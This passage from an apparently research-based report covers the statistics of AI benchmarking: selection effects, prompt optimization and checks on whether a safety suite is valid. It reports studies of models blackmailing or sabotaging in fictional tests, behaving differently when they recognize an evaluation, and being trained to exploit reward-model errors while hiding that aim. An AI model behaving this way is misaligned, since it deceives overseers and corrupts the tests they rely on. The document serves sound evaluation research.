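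On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors. With a Bonferroni correction, this lead remains significant if the company behind the model tried up to 11 variants. Similar variants tend to be lucky on the same items, so each one adds less to the winner's curse. With correlations like those in public model families, the limit would rise to between 13 and 17 variants. A limit of 27 would require a correlation of at least 0.69 between every pair of variants, or 0.85 after allowing for other estimated quantities.

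The correlation depends on what the analyst resamples. For one family of small models, it was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores, the kind of score the leaderboard uses. The smaller benchmark, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91 percent of the variance of that average, and the variants were less alike on it. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of individual questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

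### Choosing among prompts

Prompt optimizers are programs that write many versions of an instruction and keep the one that works best. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used several of them to improve text classification by the model Gemma 3 12B. They judged each prompt by its accuracy on the group of examples where it was least accurate, such as comments that mention a particular religion. To estimate the gain expected from chance alone, they resampled the examples, subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain, and recorded the largest difference. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

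| Task | Prompts tried | Best gain | Average best gain by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| Contradictions (MultiNLI) | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Toxic comments in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |

Looking only at the worst group can also hide a real gain. One prompt improved accuracy by 6.1 points in Amharic, which had been the worst language. German then became the worst, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and was not significant.

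The number of groups also affects whether a gain can be detected. Across all the MultiNLI examples, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts gave a significant gain. When the same examples were randomly divided into ten groups, none of the prompts gave a significant gain on the worst group. Similarly, if a safety suite reports only the result for its worst hazard, splitting the same number of test prompts among more hazards will make improvements harder to detect.

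Four prompts significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on the group where it had initially scored lowest. None of these gains replicated when Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made at least one of these models significantly worse. Resampling Gemma's results could not have predicted this, because every resample came from the same model.

### Remedies for selection

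A developer who fixes the list of models, prompts and analyses in advance can correct for all of them with Holm or max-T. Yang and Chen advise leaderboard operators to ask companies how many candidates they tested and to request evidence that they fixed the list before seeing any benchmark results.

If the developer did not fix the list in advance, it can select the winner on one set of items and report the winner's score on fresh ones. The fresh items can be used this way only once, because if the developer dislikes the result and picks another winner, those items have become part of the selection.

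When fresh items are scarce, the developer can repeat the selection on many random splits of the same pool. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. It starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of items that were not used to produce those prompts. In each of ten splits, half of the items determine how much weight each prompt gets, and the prompts are scored on the other half.

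On math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, choosing and scoring the best prompt on the same items gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the optimizer. Much of this gap arises because the reference value, like SIREN's estimate, is close to the average score of the whole shortlist. In these experiments, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11 percent more weight. A fairer comparison is to pick the single best prompt on one half of the items and score it on the other half. This gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than choosing and scoring on the same items, which is roughly the effect of using the items twice. For a developer who plans to deploy only the best prompt, this method is a better choice than SIREN.

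Repeating the selection is possible only if a program can carry it out. If the developer looked at the results, dropped a hazard that seemed uninteresting and rewrote two prompts, nobody can say what they would have done with a different sample.

### Behavior outside the suite

Fresh items from the same source remove the effects of selection, but the developer still learns only about that source. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading results from a single source can be. The paper tests Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic, in fictional situations where a model could reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

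Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. The researchers then trained it on thousands of examples of the model behaving well in similar situations. Examples that only showed the behavior reduced the rate to 15 percent, and examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

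A developer who resampled the test situations after this training would have found a low rate of misbehavior with a narrow interval, and the interval would be correct for situations of that type. Before the training, the test also gave some indication of how the model behaved in other situations, but afterwards it gave much less. The suite had not changed, so its validity must depend partly on how developers trained the model. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

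Another kind of training used conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It lowered the test rate just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the training text, and it gave better results in the audits. The test scores alone could not have shown which kind of training was better.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

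This study measured whether models can recognize a test, but not whether they then behave differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined both in open models. They gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. The introduction had a significant effect in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction. One model complied 30 percentage points more often when told that the situation was hypothetical.

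Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks make models look safer than they are. Their averages give only limited support for this, because models told that the situation was real were at least as cautious as models told that it was a test. Of the 15 correlations they calculated between different measures of test awareness, only one was significant. Models that were better at recognizing tests tended to have safety behavior that was less resistant to changes in framing (a correlation of −0.79).

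Other evidence is also mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may make the model more careful, or obviously dangerous tasks may cause both suspicion and caution. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its safety behavior, and one in which adding or removing remarks about a test in the model's reasoning had little effect on its answers.

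Kaplan reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

Resampling cannot measure how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, because every resample consists of test items. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of 3,000 test prompts and fails on 1 percent of those, but on 5 percent of the prompts it takes for real. Its failure rate on the suite is 1.8 percent, and resampling gives an interval from about 1.3 to 2.3 percent, but its failure rate in real use could be 5 percent.

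A developer can at least check whether telling a model that it is being tested changes its scores, by giving it each prompt with and without that announcement. Swapping the two scores within a prompt gives a sign-flip test that is valid under the same conditions as for two models. But the result may show no difference if the model recognizes the prompts as tests even without the announcement.

### Evidence that a suite is valid

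**Agreement with independent audits** is the most direct evidence. The developer ranks several models with the suite, and a separate team ranks them by other means, such as long conversations with trained testers or records of real misuse. If the two rankings were unrelated, every order of five models would be equally likely, and the rankings would match exactly with probability 1/120. Comparing the rankings this way is also a permutation test, but it shuffles models instead of items.

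The test needs models that are not closely related, because five versions of one model would give the developer little more information than one. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals.

A suite and an audit can also agree for the wrong reason. Both may rank models by general ability, a factor that Hardy and colleagues found in all the benchmarks they studied. If the fraud score measures something more specific, it should predict an audit of fraud better than the self-harm score does.

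Hardy and colleagues also checked whether the way questions are grouped into benchmarks is meaningful, by randomly reassigning the questions and refitting their statistical model. A developer could do the same with hazard labels. If the labels describe real differences, results on items with the same label should be more strongly related than they are after shuffling. But they could also be more strongly related because items with the same label share a writing style.

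**Known positive controls** show whether a suite can detect a problem that is certainly there. Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores its responses during training and, in parallel, to hide this objective. The researchers used 47 such errors in training and held out five others to check that the model had learned the general objective. Auditing teams that did not know the objective then tried to discover it.

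A suite should flag models with a planted flaw and pass otherwise identical models without it. If it flags ten out of ten independently made flawed models, the 95 percent lower limit on its detection rate is 74 percent. This figure applies only to flaws of the same kind, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Test conditions also matter. Kaplan's model trained on harmful medical advice differed clearly from its control when it answered directly, but not when it reasoned first.

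Newly written items can show whether the results extend beyond the original source. The writers should work from a description of the hazard without having seen the suite, and preferably come from several independent teams. Each team then counts as one cluster. If six teams write new fraud prompts and the new model does worse on all six sets, flipping the sign of each team's average difference gives a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. The developer can also estimate how much the results vary between sources, which is impossible with a single source, however many items it supplies.
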